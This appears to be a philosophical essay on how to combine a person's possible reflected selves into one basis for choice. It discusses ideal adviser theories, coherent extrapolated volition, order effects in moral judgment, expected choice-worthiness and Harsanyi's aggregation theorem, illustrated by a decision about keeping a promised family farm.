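# How to aggregate a probability distribution over a person's possible reflected values

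## What reflected values are and why they may form a distribution

A person's reflected values are the values they would hold after some idealized process of learning and reflection, in which they got the relevant facts right, heard the serious arguments and had enough time to think. Philosophers use the idea to explain how people can be wrong about what to want. For example, someone might want to give to a clinic because they believe it cures the sick, when it cures nobody. If they knew this, they would not want to give, and that better-informed preference seems to be the better one to follow.

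The idea of reflected values is harder to use if reflection has more than one possible result. Suppose a person could complete the process of reflection many times from the same starting point, and most runs ended in one set of values and the rest in another. The person would then have more than one possible reflected self, each with its own probability and its own view of the options. But the person has only one life and still has to choose. Ethics and decision theory both bear on how to turn this distribution into a single basis for choice, and on whether doing so is even coherent.

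### Ideal advisers

The best-developed accounts of reflected values come from the theory of well-being. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a family of "full information" accounts, in which what is good for a person is determined by the preferences (or some of them) that the person would have with better information about the world and about what each option would be like. John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges helped inspire the approach, and Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and R. M. Hare are among those who developed or endorsed it. Part of its appeal is that it can explain why someone who has never tasted pineapple, and has no desire for it, may still benefit from eating it.

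Richard Brandt gave the approach one of its standard modern forms in a 1979 book. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a forum summary by the writer Gwern, Brandt held that utility is the degree to which the world satisfies the desires of one's fully informed self. Peter Railton's 1986 version adds a step. As *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) formulates it, something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, while contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The extra step is needed because a self who knows everything has no use for a map, but would want the actual, lost person to want one. This advisory role is why theories of this kind are called "ideal adviser" theories. Shemmer objects that the adviser cannot sensibly want a person to have a desire unless there is some particular way in which the person could rationally come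 to have it. An account of the desires a person would ideally have therefore also needs an account of how the person could come to have them.

These theories are subjectivist because they hold that informed preferences make things good for the person and do not merely indicate what is good. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* makes the same distinction between preferences that constitute welfare and preferences that are evidence of it. In 2005 David Enoch used this distinction to argue against all such theories. He argued that cleaning a watch and checking its battery make sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to improve. He asked why someone who thinks that desires create value should then prefer improved desires to the ones a person has.

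Sobel answers that the added information gives people an accurate understanding of what they are choosing, which is a good reason to add it even if there is no independent right answer. He compares the procedure to a careful test of ice cream, which testers can run without a view about which flavor is best. The taster cleans her palate between flavors and is about equally hungry for each, and the testers vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not distort whichever flavor comes first.

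The answer seems right as far as it goes, but the analogy assumes that tasting doesn't change the taster. Connie Rosati's objection to ideal advisers concerns this assumption. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains that eating licorice ice cream does not give a person new tastes, whereas someone who chooses between a life of close attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks, rightly, that Rosati shows this to be a difficult problem but not an impossibility.

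Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach was unworkable. As Gwern reconstructs the argument, an adviser could get to know the candidate lives at first hand in two ways. An adviser who lives them one after another enters each later life with knowledge that someone living only that life would lack, and so may live it differently. An adviser who forgets each life before the next avoids this problem but may reach a different verdict at each stage. Gwern answers that the argument assumes an adviser who never errs, and that much of the difficulty goes away without that assumption. Another reply is that some algorithm could combine the conflicting verdicts into one, although its defenders don't specify it. A rule for aggregating reflected selves would have to be roughly this kind of algorithm.

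### Coherent extrapolated volition and "spread"

Eliezer Yudkowsky came to reflected values by asking what goal to give an artificial intelligence far more capable than people. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it holds the diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want under improvements of this sort. Arbital's later article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists three improvements for an individual: more knowledge of facts, more arguments considered, and greater self-knowledge with some added self-control. The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is whatever people's extrapolated volitions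 would agree on, but for one person only the extrapolation matters.

Yudkowsky saw that extrapolating a person's volition might not give a single result, and introduced the word "spread" for cases in which the extrapolated volition is unpredictable, intractable or random. A person might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30 percent chance of wanting one. The 30 percent can come from quantum randomness, from causes that are deterministic but unknown, or from a computation too large to carry out. These are different meanings of probability, and a person deciding what to do about the spread may care which one applies.

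Yudkowsky distinguishes spread from muddle and distance. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. A muddled volition can still be perfectly predictable. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the present person, who might agree at once, agree only after long education, or never understand it at all. A distribution over reflected selves is spread in Yudkowsky's sense, though each self may be free of muddle and all may be equally distant from the present person.

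Better reflection can sometimes reduce spread. Yudkowsky imagines a man torn between living in Detroit and living in Salt Lake City who, if he became a nicer person, would predictably move to Australia. But the wish to be a better person can also increase spread, because uncertainty about what kind of person to become carries over into many later decisions. Fred, a hunter-gatherer in the story, would need years of education before he could say how to program a safe artificial intelligence, and Yudkowsky expects that copies of Fred in different branches of a quantum universe would finish that education with different designs.

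### Why the order of reflection may matter

Runs of reflection could end in different values even if every run ends with the same complete information. The usual explanation is path dependence, meaning that the endpoint may depend on the order in which the person reads the books, has the experiences and hears the arguments, even if they eventually get through all of them. In ordinary life, a student who meets a persuasive Stoic at nineteen and a persuasive hedonist at thirty turns out differently from one who meets them in the opposite order, because the first teacher has already changed the student by the time they hear the second.

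A person who updates by Bayes' rule on two pieces of evidence reaches the same probabilities whichever piece comes first, since either order ends at the probability of the hypothesis given both. Nothing comparable guarantees that changes in what a person cares about for its own sake will have the same result in either order. In a toy model, let a number between 0 and 1 stand for how much a reader cares about keeping promises, and suppose that one book always moves the reader halfway toward 1 and another always moves the reader halfway toward 0. A reader who starts at 0.5 and reads the pro-promise book first goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. Reading the same books in the opposite order takes the reader to 0.25 and then to 0.625.

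More time does not necessarily help. If the reader keeps alternating between the books, their position keeps swinging between values close to one third and two thirds, depending on which book they read last. It would settle if each rereading had less effect than the one before. Both reading orders would lead to 0.5 if the effect faded slowly enough, but if it faded quickly, the early difference would remain. So even with a complete library, whether reflection converges depends on how minds change.

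Information also doesn't determine how to resolve conflicts that are not about information. A person has to decide how far a simple principle may override a strong intuition about a case, which desires to disown, and when to stop reflecting. Different runs of reflection could decide these questions differently. Each resulting self would probably approve of the process that produced it, so asking the selves which run went well is unlikely to settle the matter. The runs could still converge, though may well do so only partly. Even if they disagreed widely about promises or strangers, it would be surprising if any of them led an ordinary person to value eating bricks.

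### Evidence from moral judgment

Psychologists cannot run ideal reflection, but they can test whether the order of cases affects the moral judgments of people who have already reflected a good deal. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups, mainly with the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the boxcar's path. The study found order effects of similar size in all three groups, across trolley cases and two other types of moral scenario.

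The result about principles is more striking for the question of reflected values. After seeing the cases, participants said whether it is worse to use a person's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect, the core of the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 percent of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first. When the experimenters arranged two pairs of cases to favor the same conclusion, the gap widened to 70 percent against 28 percent. Among those with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

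In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman published a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with conditions meant to give expertise the best chance of making a difference. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop (in which a lever drops the victim through a trap door), in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering.

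Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Push and Switch got the same rating from 24 percent of respondents when Switch came first and 45 percent when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the share was 46 percent with Switch first and 70 percent with Drop first. Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took and made them less likely overall to rate the two cases the same. But the researchers found no sign that it reduced the effect of order. They also found no smaller effect among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share giving equal ratings moved from 26 to 56 percent. This shift was larger than among other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

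The result about principles did not replicate. In the new study, 59 percent of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine with Switch first and 62 percent with Switch second, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study differed from the original in several ways, and only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison. But the evidence is clearly better for verdicts on cases than for principles, and principles are closer to what people mean by a person's values. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later work has confirmed the findings on cases.

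Critics have asked whether a change of answer after the first case might simply be learning. It might be for novices, but this is less plausible for ethicists who have known the trolley problem for years and are unlikely to learn anything from it in a minute. A stronger objection is that the swings may be short-lived. Someone whose view shifts between Tuesday and Thursday has an unstable opinion, but the swings might cancel out over a long enough reflection.

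Recent experiments with chatbots give some evidence about how long such influences last. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that conversations with language models set up to argue from duties or from consequences moved people toward the corresponding view. Two weeks later, the shift toward duty-based judgment had partly faded, while the shift toward consequences had not. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports lasting change, but a modest effect on how severely people wanted to punish wrongdoers had disappeared at the two-week follow-up. These results suggest that some shifts outlast the experimental session, but they don't show whether the shifts would survive a lifetime of reflection.

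Persistence does not show that people were persuaded by reasons. In an experiment reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people read a chatbot's advice on the Push dilemma before giving their own judgment, and the advice influenced them whether or not it came with an argument. A defender of ideal reflection can reasonably say that a good procedure would screen out such influence.

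The same defender can say that a reflecting person who knew about order effects could try to remove them as researchers do, by considering each pair of cases in both orders. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) did this in testing language models. The method works for short vignettes, but it is much less clear how anyone could apply it to an upbringing or a marriage, because these change the person who would have to go back and try the other order.

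Because the experimenters assigned the order at random, the gap between 24 and 45 percent implies, sampling error aside, that at least 21 people in every hundred would have treated Push and Switch differently had they seen them in the other order. The gap does not identify those people or give the probability that a particular person's reflection would end in one place or another. So the studies cannot show that ideal reflection could have more than one outcome. They do remove some easy reasons for assuming that it has only one, since neither expertise nor a short period of deliberate thought eliminated the order effect.

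### Utility functions and their arbitrary unit

To combine reflected selves, we have to represent what each of them wants, and the standard tool is the utility function of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They considered preferences over lotteries, which are gambles that yield outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed four conditions. First, the person can compare any two lotteries. Second, the comparisons are transitive, so a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Third, if y ranks between x and z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y. Fourth, mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. Under these conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities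 weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, a third outcome has utility 0.5 when the person likes it exactly as much as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability 0.5 and the worst otherwise. The choice of 1 and 0 is a convention. If u represents a person's preferences, so does αu + β for any positive α and any β, because the expected value of αu + β is α times the expected value of u, plus β, and so ranks every lottery in the same order. The theorem therefore determines utilities only up to the choice of zero and unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly differ in their zero and the size of a degree, but rank days by warmth in the same order.

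When one person chooses alone, this freedom to set the zero and unit of utility does not affect which option ranks first. But when someone adds the utilities of two selves, changing one self's unit can change which option has the highest total. Changing either self's zero cannot, because it adds the same constant to every option's total.

### Mira's farm

Suppose Mira promised to keep the family farm and now wonders whether to sell it. Her reflection has two possible endpoints. Self 1, with probability 0.6, cares about how much she gives to a medical charity. Self 2, with probability 0.4, cares only about the promise. Each self's utilities run from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best. The relative scale, k, multiplies Self 2's utilities before they are added to Self 1's. The last column gives the sum weighted by the selves' probabilities.

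| Option | Self 1 | Self 2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: sell the farm, give everything | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| b: sell the farm, give half | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| c: keep the farm, give away its income | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 + 0.4k |
| d: keep the farm idle | 0 | 1 | 0.4k |

Option b always scores less than a, and d always scores less than c, so the best option is either a or c. Moving from a to c gives Self 1 half a unit less, which lowers the weighted score by 0.3, and gives Self 2 one unit more, which raises it by 0.4k. The two options therefore tie at k = 0.75. Below that value, Mira should sell the farm and give everything away; above it, she should keep the farm and give away the income.

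The two selves' utilities don't determine k, even though both run from 0 to 1, because that range was chosen separately for each self, as a convenience. If k is 1, option c wins by 0.7 to 0.6. But if Self 2's utilities are written as 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, Self 2 still has exactly the same preferences over every option and every gamble, yet the plain weighted sum for c falls to 0.5 and a wins. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* points out that a theory of well-being that merely counted satisfied desires would fail, because a strong desire for a good job should count for more than a weak desire for something else. Utilities record such differences of strength within a single self, but not how much the promise matters to Self 2 compared with how much the charity matters to Self 1. Asking each self about every possible gamble would therefore reveal nothing about k,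 which has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the content of the two sets of values or from a rule for rescaling the utilities.

Even if Mira knew the exact probability of each self, she could work out only the value of k at which options a and c tie, not whether the actual k is above or below it. If Self 1 has probability p, they tie at k = 0.5p/(1 − p), which is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and 2 when p = 0.8. Doubling k has the same effect on the choice as doubling the odds of Self 2.

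## Deciding what the probabilities stand for

The probability of 0.6 in Mira's table could stand for three different things. The difference matters because the usual argument for a weighted sum assumes only one of them.

### What "60 percent" could mean

There may be one right answer that Mira doesn't know. Suppose one way of reflecting is right for her and would lead to either Self 1 or Self 2. Then 0.6 measures her confidence that it would lead to Self 1. The answer may already follow from facts about her psychology, just as a long sum has an answer before anyone works it out. Evidence can move her confidence toward 1 or 0.

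Reflection may instead be a chance process in which six runs in ten end with Self 1, four end with Self 2, and no run counts as the real one more than any other. In that case 0.6 is a frequency, and it would still be 0.6 even if Mira knew everything about the process.

Or it may be indeterminate which endpoint counts as hers. "Ideal reflection" is vague about, for example, whether a book that reliably changes its readers' values gives them insight or only changes them without it. If some acceptable ways of making the phrase precise lead to Self 1 and others to Self 2, Mira's values are under-defined, meaning that all the facts about her beliefs and psychology don't determine one set of values as hers. The 0.6 would then have to be something like the share of acceptable specifications that lead to Self 1, and that share depends on how one counts specifications. Values can be under-defined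 to different degrees, and much of this is harmless. If the two selves disagreed only about matters that never come up, Mira could decide about the farm without settling them.

The chance process resembles an unknown answer if Mira is going to go through one run of reflection and has decided to accept whatever values it gives her. The 0.6 is then a forecast about a future event. But the run's authority comes from her decision, since nothing about the run itself makes it better than the runs that won't happen.

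### Averaging when there is an unknown answer

If there is a right answer and Mira is unsure what it is, she is in a similar position to someone choosing an investment or a medical treatment under risk. The corresponding rule is to maximize expected choice-worthiness, which means choosing the option A with the largest sum Σ pᵢ CWᵢ(A). Here pᵢ is the person's confidence in moral theory i, and CWᵢ(A) is the choice-worthiness of A on that theory, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The last column of Mira's table gives this sum with selves in place of theories, and the choice between a and c depends on k. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the rule only for theories whose values are numerical and comparable with each other, so the rule needs k as an input.

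Their case for it begins with Susan, a doctor who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, and splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan is certain that welfare should be added up, but thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it counts for nothing. Treating only Anne scores 50 on either view. Treating only Charlotte scores 0 or 100, which averages 50, and splitting the drug scores 49 or 98, which averages 73.5. Splitting seems to be the only choice that isn't reckless, even though it is certain to be slightly wrong. A rule that always follows one of the two views can't select it, because another option scores slightly higher on each view.

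*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives an example closer to Mira's. Rebecca thinks a good life is equally likely to consist in pleasure or in self-realization. She can choose a decadent life, a life of secluded study, or a life with almost as much pleasure as the first and almost as much self-realization as the second. The third choice seems clearly right, even though Rebecca knows it isn't the best life on either theory.

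The book also argues directly for treating doubts about morality like doubts about facts. It holds that someone can give a moral theory a 60 percent chance of being true even though the theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false. Whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. This argument suits Mira's case well if her reflection has a fixed outcome that nobody has computed. In another example, Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons in the relevant sense. She can't tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what makes something a person, and the book argues that it would be bizarre if she had to find that out before deciding whether to eat the chicken.

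I don't think the same argument shows that Mira can also ignore what her 0.6 stands for, at least not without a further premise. Whichever doubt Sophie has, there is a fact she could get wrong, and the average is a forecast of how well an option does by the standard that actually applies. If reflection is a chance process with no privileged run, there is no such standard, so the average has nothing to forecast. Mira could imagine that a self drawn at random will judge her choice, and the weighted sum would then be the score she should expect. But she would need a reason to care about a draw that never happens. Fairness among the possible selves might be one, although influence could also be divided fairly by a lottery or a bargain. Some formal arguments for a weighted sum don't start from ignorance, but they need premises of their own.

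### Hedden's objection

Brian Hedden doubts that moral uncertainty should affect what a person ought to do, even when there is a right answer. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, he discusses the same averaging rule under the name "maximize intertheoretic expectation". He objects partly because the rule needs comparisons between theories that the theories do not provide. For Mira, this is the problem of finding k.

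Some views also don't fit the framework. One example is the view that giving to charity is admirable but optional. If we assign giving a higher value than saving the money, then someone certain of this view would be required to give, which contradicts the view. If we assign the two equal value, then the slightest confidence in a mild egoism that favors saving makes saving the better choice, however confident the person is that giving is more admirable. Hedden also mentions absolute prohibitions. On a view that forbids any risk of murder, no gamble between murdering one person and rescuing another is exactly as good as doing nothing, so the view violates one of the conditions that guarantee a utility function.

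Hedden's last and most tentative argument is that we don't need a standard that is sensitive to moral uncertainty. We want a standard sensitive to factual ignorance because facts can be out of reach, people need guidance they can use, and ignorance of facts excuses people. These reasons may not apply to moral ignorance. If people can know basic moral truths by reasoning alone, anyone can in principle reach them. A person who wants guidance has good reason to think further, and it is disputed whether moral ignorance excuses people. Hedden also suggests that hedging between moral views shows a fetishistic concern with avoiding wrongness as such, whereas a good person cares about honesty, or about their friends and children.

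MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that this is a false choice, since a conscientious person can care both about doing right and about the things that make actions right. They add that the risk that an act is cowardly or unkind may move someone who doesn't care about wrongness in the abstract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, many philosophers find it implausible to set moral uncertainty aside, because people can't easily find out which moral principles are true and have to act anyway. It also reports an argument by Podgorski (2020) that, when a person's moral and factual beliefs are not independent, ignoring the moral beliefs sometimes leads to an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative.

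Mira has a reply that isn't open to everyone. If her values are whatever a certain process of reflection would lead her to, then she is uncertain about a fact of her own psychology. Nobody could discover that fact by pure reasoning, and Hedden agrees that uncertainty about descriptive facts should affect what a person ought to do. The charge of fetishism also looks weak here, because Mira presumably cares already about the patients and the promise, and is unsure how much each should count. But the reply doesn't help her find k, and it fails if the probabilities don't describe ignorance.

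### Following the likeliest self

A simpler rule avoids k. Under My Favourite Theory, which Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended in 2014, a person acts on the moral theory they find most credible. Many people who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians already seem to do this. Mira would follow Self 1, so she would sell the farm and give everything away, however much the promise matters to Self 2.

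The result depends on how we count selves. Suppose we notice that Self 1 is really two possible selves, each with probability 0.3, who disagree only about whether the charity should treat malaria or tuberculosis. Self 2, at 0.4, is now the likeliest, so Mira keeps the farm, even though the reasons for selling it haven't changed. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as the same only if the person is certain never to face a choice where the theories recommend different options. MacAskill and Ord reply that a real person's favorite theory will then have a tiny share of their confidence. For example, someone might have 2 percent confidence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in each of 98 versions of a rival view that gives priority to the worse off. They would have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions recommended something else.

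Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, is not persuaded by this example. He argues that if the 98 versions belong together, there must be a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. If the complaint is instead that the act is probably wrong, it relies on the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be right, and that rule can lead to cyclic choices. For reflected selves, the problem of grouping seems worse than he allows. Two runs of a long reflection will hardly ever end with exactly the same values, so the verdict depends almost entirely on how the results are grouped.

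Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory for another reason. Suppose a person is evenly split between two theories and knows that a new argument will raise their confidence in one to 0.6 and lower it in the other to 0.4, with each theory equally likely to gain. They will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory that gained and 1 on the other. My Favourite Theory always requires the risky option. But if a given theory is true, the argument will raise the person's confidence in it with probability 0.6, so the expected value of always taking the risky option is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory. Always taking the safe option is worth 4. The same is true for the other theory, so My Favourite Theory does worse on both, and showing this requires no comparison between their units. Gustafsson extends the argument to several other rules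 that avoid such comparisons, including variance normalization, a leading proposal for setting k.

If there is a right answer, following the likeliest self at least gives Mira the best chance of acting on it. If reflection is a chance process, that justification no longer applies. The rule becomes a kind of majority rule that ignores the runs ending with Self 2, and it is hard to see why six runs in ten should completely determine how she lives the only life she has.

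### Drawing lots

Mira could instead pick a self at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and do what that self wants. She would then choose a with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4 she would follow Self 2, who is indifferent between c and d, and she could break that tie in favor of c because Self 1 prefers it. This procedure doesn't require k, and it is better suited to probabilities that describe a chance process than to probabilities that describe ignorance. Mira would act on each set of values as often as if she had gone through the reflection herself.

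Choosing at random is a poor response to ignorance. The expected score of a lottery lies between the scores of its options, so it can't exceed the score of the best one. When k is 1, c scores 0.7, but the lottery between a and c scores only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64. Random choice also does badly in Gustafsson's example. A person who picks a theory at random, weighted by their current confidence, each time they have to choose can expect 3.64 on each theory. That is better than the 3.4 from following the favorite theory but worse than the 4 from the safe option.

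Lotteries also miss compromises. Suppose Mira could lease the farm to a clinic that the charity runs, and each self values this option at 0.95. The lottery never selects it, because neither self ranks it first. Yet both selves would prefer the lease to the lottery, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 for Self 1 and 0.4 for Self 2. This objection holds even if no run of reflection is privileged, and it doesn't require a common scale.

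### Acting on agreement and keeping options open

A more cautious policy is to act only where the selves agree. Mira can then discard b and d, whatever the 0.6 stands for, because neither self objects. But the policy doesn't settle the choice between a and c. If Mira does nothing in the meantime, the result depends on the default, which isn't evidence about what she should value. As things stand, doing nothing means keeping the farm, which suits Self 2. If she had already signed a contract of sale that took effect unless she cancelled it, doing nothing would suit Self 1.

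Mira could also keep her options open. Yudkowsky recommends this when an extrapolated volition has several attractors, which are endpoints that many runs of reflection settle into. This favors c over a, at least for now, because she can still sell the farm next year but probably couldn't buy it back.

The value of further reflection depends on whether there is anything to learn. Suppose there is a right answer and Mira could discover it before choosing. She would take a if it is Self 1 and c if it is Self 2, for an expected score of 0.6 + 0.4k. Without the discovery, her best expected score is the larger of 0.6 and 0.3 + 0.4k. The discovery therefore adds the smaller of 0.4k and 0.3. At k = 0.5 it adds 0.2, so waiting makes sense if the delay itself lowers her score by less than that. If reflection is a chance process, more of it will give her a settled set of values, but chance will have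 picked it, so it won't reveal which set was right all along. If her values are under-defined, no inquiry will uncover an answer, though the extra time may help her make up her mind.

### Choosing when the answer is indeterminate

Philosophers have studied this last situation as indeterminacy. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, J. Robert G. Williams describes someone who was rather drunk at a party and said something ambiguous to Mary about voting for her. They remember exactly what they said, and they know it was a borderline case of promising. They aren't missing any fact, so it makes little sense for them to look for more evidence or to hope that it will turn out to have been a promise.

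Some philosophers would reject this description because they share Timothy Williamson's view that every vague word has a sharp boundary. He thinks we can't know where the boundary is, partly because it shifts with small changes in how people use the word. If that is right, one of Mira's selves is the correct one, and there is again a case for averaging. Williams objects that moral words such as "permissible" don't shift in this way, because two communities that applied the word differently would be disagreeing about ethics rather than talking about different things. "Reflected values" is a more technical term, so its boundary might well shift. But then it would be odd for Mira to sell her farm because of a small accident in how philosophers use the phrase.

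On other theories of vagueness, Mira's confidence in the two selves may not be 0.6 and 0.4. Some philosophers hold that borderline claims are neither true nor false. Williams argues that they should have no confidence that Self 1's values are Mira's or that Self 2's are. If so, both weights are zero and the sum gives no ranking. Others hold that borderline claims are both true and false, and should have full confidence in each. With both weights at 1, options a and c tie at k = 0.5 instead of 0.75. The weight could still be 0.6 only for those who think that truth comes in degrees, and it would then measure how true it is that Self 1's values are hers.

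Small improvements give another reason to doubt that the conflict is ordinary uncertainty. Williams takes the point from Ruth Chang, who considers a person torn between giving to an arts charity and giving to a homeless charity. An extra penny for either would leave the person torn, but it would settle the matter if they were simply maximizing an expected value and found the two equal. Under the weighted sum, a small gift would settle Mira's choice in the same way. At k = 0.75, where a and c tie, a gift that raised c from 0.5 to 0.51 for Self 1 would make c win by 0.606 to 0.6. If it is indeterminate whose values are hers, the gift doesn't settle her choice, since Self 1 still prefers a and Self 2 still prefers c. The argument counts against exact probabilities more than against probabilities in general. If k is 0.75 but Mira's confidence in Self 1 is anything from 0.5 to 0.7, the gift doesn't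 settle her choice either.

Preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked in this way are called incomplete. They produce a puzzle when chance is involved, which Caspar Hare discussed in "Take the Sugar" (2010). To adapt it to Mira, suppose that a coin toss has put option a in one sealed envelope and option c in the other, and that the left envelope also contains a hundred dollars for the charity. Hare favors taking the left envelope, because it offers the same chances of a and c as the right one, plus the money. The puzzle is that Mira may also seem to have no reason to prefer either envelope, since the money is too little to settle the comparison between a and c, whichever one it is added to. Mira's selves support Hare, because Self 1 prefers the left envelope and Self 2 has no objection.

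Indeterminacy doesn't make every choice equally good. Williams gives the example of someone who has promised to bring something blue and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. The spoon would keep the promise, but it is indeterminate whether the fork would, so surely they should bring the spoon. Likewise, if an option were best for Mira on every acceptable way of specifying her values, she should take it.

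Where no option is best in this way, Williams proposes that the person simply choose. On the theory in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), rational agents resolve the indeterminacy capriciously and at random, but their earlier choices then constrain their later ones. *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* applies this theory to conflicts among a person's own values. On this view, Mira may side with Self 2 without holding a lottery at 0.6 to 0.4, because her choice need not match those odds. The constraint on later choices prevents waste. Without it, she could turn down a good offer for the farm this year out of loyalty to the promise, then sell it for less next year to help the charity. She would have broken the promise anyway, and the charity would get less than if she had sold at once.

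To settle the matter by voting or averaging their views, the selves would need weights, a voting rule and a decision about which selves take part. If nothing settles Mira's values, perhaps nothing settles these either. Some procedures are still worse than others. People who can't agree on how to vote can still all reject a procedure under which everyone loses badly, and Mira's selves can both reject a lottery when the lease to the clinic is available.

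Mira could also stop deferring to her possible selves and commit to one set of values now. If she is already sure that she should keep her promise, and would still be sure after hearing the case against it, then leaving the decision to a process that might have gone either way risks something she cares about. If she has no firm convictions yet, there is a plausible argument against committing now, which is that she loses nothing by deferring. She gains by waiting if reflection would converge, and if it wouldn't, one outcome is as good as another.

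## Whether a weighted sum of utilities is coherent

The examples of Susan and Rebecca make averaging look sensible, but each relies on an intuition about a single case, and both assume there is a right answer. The economist John Harsanyi's argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) relies on neither. He proved that if a society's ranking of policies meets a few conditions, it must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The proof doesn't require the members to be different people, so they can also be the selves one person might become.

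### Harsanyi's theorem

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the conditions exactly, and they carry over to Mira with little change. Take a set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Each self's preferences over these lotteries obey expected utility theory. So does the aggregate, which is the single ranking of the same lotteries that Mira will act on. The aggregate also satisfies the Pareto condition: if every self finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the aggregate, and if some self strictly prefers it, so does the aggregate. It follows that there are positive weights w₁ and w₂ such that the aggregate always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of

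V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the selves' utilities. The selves have to agree on how likely each outcome is, because the result fails when beliefs differ, as Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, explains.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) proves the theorem by swapping equally good gambles. We can follow the argument using Mira's options and one more outcome, z, in which she sells the farm and a swindler takes the money. Both selves give z a utility of 0, and we can set V(z) = 0 as well.

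One coin toss gives Mira c or z, and another gives her b or d. Each toss has an expected utility of 0.25 for Self 1 and 0.5 for Self 2, so both selves are indifferent between the tosses. By the Pareto condition, the aggregate is indifferent too. Since the aggregate obeys expected utility theory, the average of V(c) and V(z) must equal the average of V(b) and V(d). Because V(z) = 0, it follows that V(c) = V(b) + V(d).

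Self 1 finds b exactly as good as a coin toss between a and z, while Self 2 gives all three a utility of 0. So V(b) is half of V(a). If we write w₁ for V(a) and w₂ for V(d), then V(c) = 0.5w₁ + w₂, which is Self 1's utility for c times w₁, plus Self 2's utility for c times w₂. The same steps work for any other pair of utilities. Both weights are positive, because Self 1 prefers a to z and Self 2 prefers d to z, and in each case the other self is indifferent.

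The weighted sum comes mostly from the first step, which replaces an outcome that satisfies both selves at once with a gamble that satisfies one or the other. Under expected utility theory, we already value a gamble by adding up its parts. The step also assumes that we can combine any result for one self with any result for the other. Harsanyi relied on this assumption in 1955 but stated it only in 1992. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the original theorem holds without it, but the proof is less intuitive and the weights may not be unique. For example, if both selves had the same utilities, only the total of their weights would matter. Harsanyi's original version also used a weaker Pareto condition, which required only that the aggregate be indifferent whenever everyone is, and so allowed zero or negative weights.

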